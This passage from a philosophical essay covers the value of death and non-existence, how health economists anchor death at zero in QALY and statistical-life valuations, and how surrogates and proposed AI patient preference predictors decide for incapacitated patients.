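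Comparativists face a different problem. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that, with a few plausible assumptions, comparativism leads to what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. This is the claim that for any population with very good lives, there is a better one in which everyone has a life barely worth living. The steps are easiest to follow with invented numbers:

| | Ten original people | 1,000 additional people |
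|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 90 each | Never exist |
| Outcome B | 91 each | 1 each |
| Outcome C | 2 each | 2 each |

Outcome B is better than A for the ten original people, who each gain a point. If comparativism is true, B is also better for the additional thousand, whose lives are just worth living. B is then better for everyone who would exist in either outcome, so it seems better than A. C has a higher total than B, at 2,020 against 1,910, and that total is shared equally, so C seems at least as good as B. It follows that C is better than A, although the lives in C are barely worth living.

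A non-comparativist can reject the step from A to B because, on this view, existing in B isn't better for the additional thousand people than never existing. A comparativist can accept the conclusion or reject one of the other assumptions. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest caution about the assumption that one outcome must be better than another if it is better for everyone who would exist in either.

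### Whether satisfying a new desire is a benefit

One can also deny that there is a reason to create happy people, on the grounds that satisfying their desires would not make things better. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal. Fehige calls this *antifrustrationism*. Parfit's example of a free drug whose only effect is to make you want more of it makes this view attractive. Once you want the drug, you may be better off with a supply of it than with an unsatisfied craving, but you hardly seem better off than if you had never wanted it.

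If this is true of every desire, the daughter's satisfied desires add nothing to the case for having her, and her frustrated ones count against it. A life with every desire satisfied would be only as good for her as never existing, and any ordinary life, however happy, would be worse because it contains some frustration. The view also has awkward consequences for choices within a life. Of the dialysis patient's five desires, another year would frustrate two with a combined strength of 8, and dying now would frustrate two with a combined strength of 7. Counting only frustrations makes dying better for her by 1, whereas counting satisfactions too favoured living by 7.

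David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion about pleasure and pain. He holds that the absence of pain is better than pain even if nobody exists to enjoy that absence, but that pleasure is better than its absence only if someone exists to be deprived of it. He concludes that coming into existence is worse in one way than never existing and better in none. Bradley (2010) objects in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* that if pleasure is good and its absence is not, pleasure must be better than its absence. Benatar could reply that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, but Bradley sees no reason to say this about pleasure and not about pain.

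In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel (2019) defends *asymmetric comparativism*, the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, while a good life is *incommensurable* with never existing, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good for them.

Nebel's explanation starts from conditional desires, which can be satisfied, frustrated or, if the condition isn't met, cancelled. A woman may want her children to inherit her house if she dies next week. She should prefer surviving, which cancels the desire, to dying without leaving them the house, which frustrates it. But she need not prefer satisfying the desire to cancelling it, since that would mean preferring to die. So other things being equal, frustration is worse than cancellation, but satisfaction need not be better than cancellation.

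Nebel suggests that everything good for a person is similarly good only on some condition that requires her to exist. Pleasure, for example, may be good for a being only if that being is or has been conscious. This would explain why nobody regrets that a rock feels no pleasure, for the rock's sake. If the daughter never exists, all these goods are cancelled. A happy life would satisfy them, which is no better than cancelling them, and a miserable life would frustrate them, which is worse. Nebel acknowledges that people who think pleasure is good unconditionally will probably reject this account.

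Every happy life contains some disappointments. On Nebel's account it is therefore worse in some ways than never existing and better in none, which seems to bring back Benatar's conclusion. Nebel answers that being worse in some ways and better in none doesn't make something worse overall if some of the values are incommensurable. In the following table, which puts numbers on Nebel's example, *y* is a value that is incommensurable with both 5 and 6:

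| | Respect 1 | Respect 2 | Respect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 6 | *y* |
| Option B | 6 | *y* | 5 |
| Option C | *y* | 5 | 6 |

B is better than A in one respect and worse in none. The same is true of C compared with B, and of A compared with C. If this were enough to make an option better overall, each option would be worse than one of the others, which is impossible.

Nebel's reply blocks the argument that all happy lives are worse than never existing, but it doesn't show how much suffering makes a life worse than never existing. Lives that are miserable overall are easier to rank, even if they contain some good things. Such a life is worse than some possible life with much less suffering and nothing good in it, and that life is worse than never existing. Nebel leaves the full theory of lives in between to later work.

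### Very early death and never existing

Pummer and Nebel both compare never existing with dying very early, but they draw opposite conclusions. Pummer imagines something that lasts for one second and is a person only if it has enough of some property, perhaps a psychological capacity. In one scenario it has barely enough, so a person called Lucy, who would otherwise have had eighty good years, exists for a second and then dies. In the other it has slightly too little, so Lucy never exists.

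On the deprivation account, Lucy's death is very bad for her, and it would be worse if she had lost a thousand good years. On non-comparativism, never existing is no loss for her. Pummer finds it implausible that such a slight difference could change the value so much, and concludes that never existing is also worse for Lucy, even in a world where she never exists. This goes further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, who require her to exist for the comparison to hold.

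A critic might say there is no sharp boundary between being a person and not being one. Pummer replies that it would then be indeterminate whether Lucy suffers an enormous loss or none, which seems about as implausible. The non-comparativist would do better to deny that Lucy's death after one second is such a great loss. On McMahan's account, her loss would be tiny because she has almost no psychological connection to her later self, so the difference between the two scenarios would nearly disappear.

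Nebel also thinks a very early death can be a small loss. An asteroid might kill Ziggy, who has just been conceived, and Addie, who is twenty. Both would otherwise live to eighty. If their futures would be happy, many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose more years. If their futures would be miserable, the asteroid seems better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it would spare him twenty more years of suffering.

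McMahan's discount explains the judgment about happy futures. If it also applied to suffering, it would wrongly make Ziggy's escape from misery less valuable than Addie's, but McMahan doubts that suffering should be discounted the same way. Nebel instead suggests that most of the goods in a human life depend on capacities and desires that Ziggy doesn't yet have. An early death cancels those goods. This is better than a life that would frustrate them, but not clearly worse than one that would satisfy them.

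If losing a happy future is less bad the earlier a person dies, it is natural to think that never existing is no loss at all. Likewise, if escaping a miserable future is better the earlier she dies, never existing would seem better still. Pummer's conclusion will be more plausible to someone who believes that a newborn's death is among the worst deaths. Someone who thinks that dying is much less bad for a newborn than for an adult of twenty can agree with Nebel, and need not think that the couple's daughter would miss out on anything if they didn't have her.

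## How surveys and economists put a number on being dead

A health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between dialysis, which keeps people alive, and hip replacements, which let people walk without pain. To compare them, it needs a scale that covers both length and quality of life and includes a value for death. Researchers can't survey the dead, so they ask living people to compare possible lives, including some that end immediately.

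### Trading years and taking risks

The usual unit is the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, in *The Zero-Condition*, give the standard formula:

QALYs = value of the health state × years lived in it

If a year on dialysis is worth 0.6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), five more years give the patient 3 QALYs and dying now gives her none. The deprivation account uses the same calculation, with welfare instead of health.

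The 0.6 would normally come from the public, not from patients. Researchers describe health with a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. They ask members of the public to imagine being in some of the possible health states and to value them, then estimate values for the rest with a statistical model.

In a *time trade-off*, the respondent chooses between ten years in the health state and a shorter time in full health. Both lives end in death. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent has no preference. If that happens at *t* years, the value of the state is

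V = t / 10

*Unconscious death thoughts* (Stalmeier, Rencz and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a wheelchair. If seven years in full health seem as good as ten in a wheelchair, a year in a wheelchair is worth 0.7 of a year in full health.

In a *standard gamble*, the respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health, with probability *p*, or kills at once. When the two seem equally good,

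V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Someone who would accept a 20% risk of death to escape dialysis, but no more, values dialysis at 0.8.

The time trade-off compares a longer life with a shorter one, so respondents don't have to say how good or bad being dead is. In the standard gamble, death is one of the possible results. A person who dreads dying will accept less risk of death to avoid dialysis, so she seems to value life on dialysis more than others do, even if she dislikes it just as much.

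Both methods also assume that people are willing to trade. A respondent who refuses on principle to give up any life values every state at 1, as if it were full health. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) cites a study in which more than 40% of respondents did not realise that a ten-year time trade-off implied dying earlier than they could otherwise expect.

### States worse than dead

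Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years bedridden and in severe pain. The ordinary time trade-off can't record this preference, because nobody can choose fewer than zero years of full health. Researchers therefore use another task for such states.

In a standard gamble, they can make immediate death the certain option and offer a gamble between full health and the bad state. When the two seem equally good, 0 = p + (1 − p)V, so

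V = −p / (1 − p)

If a respondent will gamble only when the chance of full health is at least 75%, the state gets a value of −3. If she requires 99%, the value is −99. Positive values can't exceed 1, but negative values have no lower limit, so a few extreme answers can dominate an average.

A British time trade-off survey in the 1990s had the same difficulty. The lowest value it could record was −39, for someone who would accept three months in the state only if 117 months of full health came with them. The researchers rescaled the negative answers so that the lowest became −1. A later study for England also had a minimum of −1, but took it to mean "−1 or worse". Sampson and colleagues regard both decisions as arbitrary and point out that they contradict each other.

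In a newer task, respondents imagine ten years of full health followed by ten years in the bad state. They say how many years of full health, *t*, would be equally good, and the state's value is (*t* − 10)/10. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) gives the example of someone who answers five years. The state's value is then −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, because a respondent can't give up more than the ten good years, however bad she thinks the state is.

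Surveys commonly use the ordinary task for states better than dead and switch to the newer task for states worse than dead. *Assessing a dire fate* (2025) reports that using the newer task for every state produces more negative values and lower values overall, and that the negative values track severity better.

A single number may not describe these states anyway. The dialysis patient might accept a month of severe pain to see her daughter qualify, but prefer death to ten years of it. Multiplying a fixed value by time cannot represent a state that is better than being dead for a month but worse for a decade. In *The Better than Dead Method* (2014), van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues asked people directly whether they preferred being dead to spending various lengths of time in a state, and found this pattern for a small number of states. Religious respondents had about four times the odds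 of preferring a state to being dead. The states presumably wouldn't feel that much better to them, so the answers seem to reflect views about death as well as illness.

The uncertainty affects official values. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that in the study for England, the worst state scored −0.285 and 5.1% of states were worse than dead, compared with over a third in the British values from the 1990s. The newest UK values come from 1,200 interviews, reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026). ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* gives their worst state as −0.567. The two recent studies describe the worst state in the same words, but ten years in it is a loss of about 2.9 QALYs on the English values and 5.7 on the new UK ones.

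### Imagining oneself or a child

Values also depend on whose life the respondent imagines. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, asked British adults to value the worst health state for themselves and for a ten-year-old child, in either order. In one model, the state was worth −0.796 for the adult and 0.059 for the child. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the adult questionnaire describes being confined to bed and the child's describes "a lot of problems" with walking. But respondents also favoured longer lives for the child even in worse health, so they may have been reluctant to shorten a child's life.

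The same people gave different answers when the task changed:

| How respondents compared the worst state with death | Better than dead for themselves | Better than dead for a child |
|---|---|---|
| Rating both on a scale from 0 to 100 | 37% | 70% |
| Time trade-off | 23% | 42% |
| Choosing between ten years in the state and immediate death | 23% | 33% |

Only 53% gave the same verdict about themselves in all three tasks, and 37% did so about the child. *The Effect of Perspective, Duration, and Views on Death* (2026) adds that it matters whether adults decide what is best for a child or imagine what the child would want. A state can be judged better than dead on one question and worse than dead on the other.

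The method researchers use to place death on the scale affects how many health states count as worse than being dead. In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between pairs of described lives. *The Impact of Different DCE-Based Approaches When Anchoring Utility Scores* (2016) tested four ways of using such choices to place dead at zero. All four ranked the health states in the same order, but they put different proportions of them below zero. Respondents seem to know fairly well which illnesses they would mind most, but to be much less sure at what point they would rather be dead.

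### Whose answers decide

Schneider objects to letting the public's answers count against patients who want to live. Suppose Alice's health state has a value of −0.1 and a free treatment would give her ten more years in it. The treatment produces −1 QALY, so it fails an economic evaluation, even if Alice enjoys her life and is desperate to be treated.

Her score can also affect other patients. In an example adapted from Schneider, a treatment costs £38,000 a patient and adds ten years of life, and the health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY. Bob's health is worth 0.2 and Claire's 0.4, so they gain an average of 3 QALYs, at £12,667 per QALY. If Alice joins the group, the average gain falls to 1.67 and the cost rises to £22,800, so nobody gets the treatment. If her years counted as zero, the cost would be £19,000 and all three would get it.

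In the survey, taxpayers said how they would feel about being ill themselves, not whom the public service should treat. This weakens the argument that their answers should count because taxpayers should have a say in how the service spends money. A woman who would rather die than be confined to bed may be appalled to learn that her answer helped deny treatment to bedridden people.

Patients tend to give higher values. When researchers in Sweden asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health, even the worst state was valued at 0.34. This may be partly because people who found such a state unbearable had died or were too ill to answer. It would still be odd to tell a patient who is glad to be alive that she is mistaken.

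Schneider would count every extra year of life as worth at least zero. This rule protects Alice, and patients can still refuse treatment they don't want. But it would also count ten more years of agony as no loss, which is wrong as a claim about welfare, even if the rule is sensible for a health service.

### Whether dead has to be zero

Sampson and colleagues want to remove death from these surveys. They trace the convention to early measures of health, including one from 1970 that treated death as a complete loss of function. In 1972 George Torrance and colleagues kept death at zero, though they called the choice arbitrary and allowed for states worse than dead. Any two reference points can fix a scale, as freezing and boiling water do for temperature. One could therefore set full health at 1 and the worst health state at 0, so that no state would have a negative value.

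Whatever health value a dead person was given, they would have no QALYs, because zero years multiplied by any value is zero. The three economists returned to the argument in *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024). In a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Why are QALYs 0 when you are dead?* (2024), they explain that giving the dead a health value is pointless because "no QALYs can be generated by a dead person". On this reading, the convention of scoring dead as 0 doesn't commit anyone to the view that the dead have neutral welfare rather than no welfare at all.

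Treating death as a health state also has strange results. An EQ-5D questionnaire filled in for a corpse would describe someone who can't do anything but has no pain or anxiety. Many official value sets score that combination above zero, the value assigned to being dead.

Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2018) had earlier made the opposing case in *Setting Dead at Zero*. They argue that multiplying quality by time requires a true zero, and that its position determines how much saving lives counts relative to improving them. According to a summary by Radboudumc (2018), the medical centre where they worked, they reasoned that there has to be a state whose duration makes no difference, and that only being dead could be that state. Sampson and colleagues reply that health services need to measure only gains in QALYs, and that differences between values stay in proportion wherever one puts the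 zero.

That reply works when two treatments affect the same years of life, but not when one of them adds years. Suppose that dialysis is worth 0.6 and the worst state −0.6 on the usual scale. Setting the worst state to zero and keeping full health at 1 raises dialysis to 0.75:

| | Dead = 0 | Worst state = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Five extra years of life on dialysis | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 |
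| Eight years in full health instead of on dialysis | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 |

A transplant for someone who would live eight years without it is the better use of money if dead is set at zero, but extending someone's life on dialysis is better if the worst state is set at zero, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Sampson and colleagues accept that a new reference point would affect decisions about cost-effectiveness, but here the change goes further and reverses a choice between saving a life and improving one.

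Roudijk and colleagues are right that the zero matters, but setting it doesn't require anyone to rate being dead. The scale needs a zero where another year of life is neither a gain nor a loss, and a living person can consider that without imagining what death is like. One of Sampson and colleagues' alternatives comes close to this by asking respondents to compare each state with "a state of health as bad as being dead". In small trials, this gave values similar to the usual ones, and more people answered. Unconsciousness, another of their suggestions, is less convincing because respondents in the 1990s ranked it above death on average, even though an unconscious person may feel no more than a dead one.

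Even a well-placed zero may not be comparable between people. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* points out that if Rachel and Ross each score being dead at 0, they still might not lose equally by dying. Averaging their answers assumes that the distance from dead to full health is the same for both.

### The value of a statistical life

Transport and environmental agencies usually want a figure in money. Suppose that a crash barrier would reduce the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 drivers, and that each would pay at most $500 for it. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this the *value of a statistical life*:

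$500 ÷ 1/10,000 = $5 million

Economists use surveys, or the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, to estimate how much people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million per statistical life. Britain's National Health Service puts a price on healthy years instead, and Greaves (2014), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, reports a limit of around £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

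Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, objects that the method relies on people not knowing who will die. A common test for public projects asks whether the people who gain could compensate everyone who loses. A driver might accept $500 for an extra risk of 1 in 10,000. But if she knew the project would kill her, and she couldn't leave money to anyone, no sum would be enough, because she couldn't spend it.

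Broome imagines that a computer has put the names of a project's victims in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone accepts a modest payment and the project goes ahead. If someone opens it, the victims refuse every offer and the project fails by an infinite margin, even though it would kill the same people either way. The method would also rank a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore risks as small as 1 in 10 million, a country of 50 million could kill five of them at random and record no cost.

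The economist E. J. Mishan defended the method by arguing that people are the best judges of their own interests, even when they misjudge the risk. Broome answers that they do not know the most important fact, whether they will die. The government knows that somebody will die, and that no payment would satisfy that person.

According to Greaves, economists usually respond that they are valuing reductions in risk rather than lives. That fits how most safety policies work, since nobody knows in advance whom a crash barrier will save. But a risk is bad only because of what might happen, so it is odd to say that a risk of death matters and death itself has no value.

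A better reply is that the infinite payment reflects the uselessness of money to the dead. Suppose that being alive is worth $5 million to the driver and that she has no heirs. She gets to enjoy a payment *C* only if she survives, so for a risk *p* she needs (1 − p)C to equal p × $5 million:

| Risk of death | Payment she would need | Risk × $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $500 |
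| 10% | $556,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 90% | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| 99% | $495 million | $4.95 million |
| Certain | No sum is enough | $5 million |

The payment rises without limit, although her life is worth the same finite amount throughout. Broome had already made this point in 1978, writing that if no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, nobody would conclude that fine weather is infinitely valuable.

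The reply answers the sealed-box case only if economists stop using compensation as the measure. They would have to count each death as a $5 million loss whether or not anyone knows the victim's name, which makes a thousand deaths a thousand times as bad as one. Broome (2022) recommends this kind of reform in *How to value a person's life*. He accepts that it may be fairer to spread a risk over many people than to impose it on one, but treats fairness as a separate consideration.

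### What a risky choice reveals

Even after this correction, it is unclear what the $5 million measures. The economist Allan Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, derives the formula behind it:

value of a statistical life = (utility if alive − utility if dead) ÷ utility of an extra dollar

*Utility* here is a number for how strongly someone prefers a result. Her "utility if dead" is how she rates her death beforehand, not how well off she would be after dying. In Allan Feldman's model, this rating combines the value she places on leaving money to her heirs with her fear of death.

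In the model, these attitudes can greatly change the value of a statistical life. One example is a person who spends $25,000 a year and whose statistical life is valued at $1 million. If she came to care more about her heirs, while her fear and spending stayed the same, that value would fall to $750,000, then $400,000, and eventually zero. At zero, she would hold $575,000 of life insurance and pay nothing to be safer. She would enjoy her future years as much as before, but she would mind losing them less because her family would be well provided for.

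Three people might each pay $500 to avoid the same 1-in-10,000 risk of death, but for different reasons. A woman of forty expects many more good years. A man of eighty has few years left but is terrified of dying, and money is worth less to him because he has little time to spend it. A mother worries about who would raise her children. Each payment implies a value of $5 million for a statistical life, though death would deprive the three of very different amounts of good life. The payment reflects only the total gap in value between living and dying, so an economist can't tell how much of it comes from lost years, fear or family.

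This gap lies entirely within one row of the attitude grid. A survey about risk could at best measure the 11 points between the ratings that the dialysis patient, while alive, gives to living and to dying, but it can't fill in her blank row.

Allan Feldman suggests asking how much people would pay to lengthen their lives by a known amount. Greaves describes starting instead with a minor complaint, which people can price more easily. If someone would pay $20 to avoid a day's headache, and the headache reduces the value of that day from 1 to 0.9, a healthy day is worth $200 and a healthy year $73,000. Five years on dialysis, counted as 3 QALYs, would then be worth $219,000.

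Neither method requires putting a price on a risk of death, so both come closer to measuring what the deprivation account says a person loses. But the headache calculation still relies on a scale with a meaningful zero. Broome also points out that people have different preferences at different stages of life, and that combining them into one value requires a judgment that can't be derived from those preferences.

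## Deciding for patients who can no longer be asked

If a stroke leaves the dialysis patient unable to understand her options, someone else has to decide within the week whether to continue her treatment. Doctors and courts have to act even though philosophers still disagree about whose values count, so they have adopted rules about whom to consult and in what order.

### The usual order

Doctors first look for an *advance directive*, the instructions a person leaves while she can still make her own medical decisions. A directive may name a *surrogate*, someone to decide for her, or list treatments she would refuse. If her instructions don't cover the situation, the surrogate should use *substituted judgment* and choose what she would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the surrogate should choose what is good for her, or in her *best interests*. The Stanford Encyclopedia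 of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls this the orthodox view. Its rationale is that competent patients may refuse treatment even when refusing is bad for them, and they shouldn't lose that right when they can no longer make decisions.

Some of the leading American cases concerned patients who would never wake up. Karen Quinlan was 21 when she permanently lost consciousness, and in 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed her father to refuse life support for her. The judges had no doubt that if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware that she would soon return to the same condition, she could choose to stop life support. *Compliance With Advance Directives* (Lynch, Mathes and Sawicki, 2008) describes two later rulings. In 1985 the same court let surrogates decide by the patient's best interests where substituted judgment (choosing as the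 patient would have) was impossible. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that patients keep the right to refuse care after losing capacity, but that states may demand clear and convincing evidence of what they wanted.

The judges imagined Quinlan becoming lucid for an interval and judging the unconscious life she actually faced. This avoids the conditional fallacy. A surrogate who asked only what she would want if she were conscious would be imagining a healthy young woman with no reason to die.

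*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment, the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the surrogate should act on the answer. A surrogate can be right about what the patient would have decided and still doubt that they should act on it.

### When one of the options is death

Suppose the dialysis patient had often told her daughter that she would rather die than live without being able to hold a conversation. What the standards recommend depends on how the stroke leaves her:

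| Her condition after the stroke | Substituted judgment | Best interests |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently unconscious | Stop dialysis | No clear answer |
| Awake, confused and in constant pain | Stop dialysis | Stop dialysis |
| Awake, unable to converse, enjoying music and visits | Stop dialysis | Continue |

Surrogates who apply the best interests standard usually look to general goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and recovery. None of these is at stake for a permanently unconscious patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that lawyers first developed directives for such patients, who have no present interests that could conflict with their earlier ones. Directives work well in these cases, but they were later applied to stroke and dementia patients who do have such interests.

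If she can still enjoy music, continuing dialysis for a while won't resolve the conflict, because her enjoyment won't show that she would have agreed to the dialysis before the stroke.

Best interests can also be more personal than a list of general goods. A child who can't understand a medical decision may love painting or dancing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a surrogate should consider this. The surrogate still isn't reconstructing the child's own decision, since the child has never been able to make one.

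### Margo and the antibiotics

In 1991 the medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness once she had dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* considers the case in which she catches pneumonia and antibiotic tablets could save her.

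Dworkin would follow the directive, and *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) sets out the argument from autonomy. One reason to respect people's choices is that they usually know what is good for them. This *evidentiary view* gives directives little weight, since people are poor judges of conditions they have never been in. Dworkin finds it inadequate because we also let people make choices that they admit are bad for them, such as giving up a treatment so that someone else can have it. He prefers the *integrity view*, on which people are entitled to shape their lives by their own values. It gives directives a lot of weight, since the way a life ends is part of its shape.

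Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, doctors should give him the blood, because he has made a new decision. But if he begs while deranged by an accident, and would be appalled when he recovered his senses after a transfusion, Dworkin thinks doctors should withhold it. This is because the man didn't change his mind while he was competent, not because he would regret the transfusion. Dworkin would give blood to a sane man who was certain to regret it tomorrow. Margo didn't change her mind while she was competent either, so on this argument her directive stands.

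The argument is harder to accept in Margo's case, because she will never recover and be appalled. According to *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, respecting a person's autonomy requires honouring only the desires she still has. Dworkin also assumes that the woman who signed and the woman with pneumonia are the same person, and admits that many of his conclusions would fail if they were not.

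Another of Dworkin's arguments concerns what is good for Margo. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* explains that he distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of a round of golf, from *critical interests*. When a critical interest is frustrated, a person's life goes worse whether or not she feels it. If it mattered greatly to Margo not to end her life in dementia, years of contented dementia could make her life as a whole worse.

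The deprivation account can't settle this, because the dispute is about which scores to use. Suppose the antibiotics would give her five more years. She would rate each year at 6 while living it, so by those scores dying now would deprive her of 30. Her earlier self would have rated each year at −8, and by those scores dying now would spare her 40.

Dresser (1995) replies in *Dworkin on Dementia* that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that people with dementia have a disability and that society has moral and legal duties to protect their interests. On this view, the doctors should treat Margo's pneumonia.

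Margo may be happy only because she can no longer see what has happened to her, much as the gardener is happy only because of the drug. But the campaigner could still decline the drug, whereas Margo already has dementia, and withholding antibiotics won't restore her mind. Someone can agree with Nagel that such a loss is a terrible misfortune and still think the years she has left are worth having.

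The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related challenge to Dworkin. A surrogate's decision can affect only the rest of Margo's life, so it is unclear how her past interests can bear on it. Dworkin's supporters can answer that her earlier wish was about this period, just as a wish about one's funeral is about a time after death.

### The capacity to value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska rejects a premise of each of Dworkin's arguments: that patients like Margo have lost the capacity for autonomy, and that they can no longer form critical interests. She distinguishes having values from working out how to act on them, two abilities that Dworkin treats as one. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may forget every few minutes what she was doing and still be convinced that family matters or that one should help others. She can't organise a visit to her sister, but a surrogate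 can do that for her.

On Jaworska's view, a patient's present interests keep their authority as long as she can still value things. The three positions can be compared by imagining two versions of Margo when she catches pneumonia:

| | She enjoys her days but no longer values anything | She still thinks it important to be with her family |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Withhold antibiotics | Withhold antibiotics |
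| Dresser | Give antibiotics | Give antibiotics |
| Jaworska | Withhold antibiotics | Give antibiotics |

In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins discusses a patient who no longer forms new values but still cares deeply about some things, and who therefore fits the right-hand column. Hawkins also reports that McMahan, who discounts future goods according to psychological connection, sides with Dworkin.

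Jaworska gives the most convincing answer for the right-hand column. The objection to consulting Margo was that she only has pleasures, but in this case she has a conviction about what matters. The left-hand column is harder, because Jaworska's argument lets the earlier values prevail there without explaining why a pleasant life should stop being worth saving when the person living it no longer thinks that anything matters. In practice it may also be difficult to tell whether a patient values her daughter's visits or just enjoys them, and a mistake could lead to her death.

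Clinicians tend to favour the current preferences of a patient with dementia. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* contrasts this with philosophers' usual preference for the patient's earlier wishes. It argues that dementia is a transformative experience and that the resulting changes in preference are legitimate. A person could try to prevent the dispute by writing that doctors should follow her directive even if she later seems happy. This would remove any doubt about what she wanted, but Dresser could still deny that she had the authority to decide it.

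### How accurately relatives predict

Most patients leave no directive that covers their situation, so surrogates have to work out what they would have wanted. Researchers test surrogates by asking patients who can still decide about imagined illnesses, then asking a relative to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them.

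Doctors don't necessarily know what their patients want either. Lynch and colleagues describe SUPPORT, a large study of seriously ill patients in American hospitals that began in 1989. In its first phase, 31% of patients preferred not to have cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which tries to restart a stopped heart, but just under half of their doctors knew this.

An overall accuracy of 68% can be better or worse than it sounds. Imagine 100 patients whose hearts stop, of whom 70 would want CPR and 30 would not, and suppose for simplicity that CPR always works. One surrogate assumes that everybody wants it. Another is right about seven in ten of the patients in each group:

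| | Assumes everyone wants CPR | Right about 70% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Revived, as they wanted | 70 | 49 |
| Allowed to die, as they wanted | 0 | 21 |
| Revived against their wishes | 30 | 9 |
| Allowed to die against their wishes | 0 | 21 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Both surrogates are 70% accurate, but one never lets a patient die who wanted to live, while the other does so 21 times. The first instead revives 21 more people against their wishes. Which surrogate is worse depends on how bad each error is for the patient, which accuracy doesn't measure.

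### Predictors built from data

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a computer to supplement surrogates' guesses. Their patient preference predictor would use a large survey to link people's treatment choices to facts such as age and gender, then predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of a group and ignores her own reasons.

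In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose to answer this objection with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots. Developers would *fine-tune* the model, meaning train it further, on material by or about one patient, which could include her emails, medical records and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. The resulting model, called a P4, would predict which treatments she would want, how strongly she would want them, and how she would want others to make the decision. The paper describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether to stop tube feeding. A P4 trained on her own writing might predict that she would accept tube feeding, even if most women like her would refuse it.

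Tests so far have used simpler systems or people who could still speak for themselves. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, using demographic facts, information likely to be in medical records, or richer details about personal preferences. The models were up to 70.6% accurate in predicting whether people would want CPR, and all three did better than the participants' own partners.

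In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of a person's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. It predicted about 70% of them correctly. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent as their proxy and consider five situations in which they might need CPR, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Fifteen well-educated volunteers are too few to show how the agent would perform for patients in general. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore that is building on this prototype, with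 a new system intended to help people work through such choices while they can still make them.

### Errors, consent and authority

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient. If doctors follow the prediction and she dies, she can't confirm that it was right. If she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports on a planned test at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. The test can check predictions only for patients who survive and later say what they wanted. A predictor that wrongly recommended letting patients die could therefore look accurate, because the patients who died would be left out of the results. Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors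 on competent people with hypothetical cases, which avoids this bias but assumes that people know what they would want in a real crisis.

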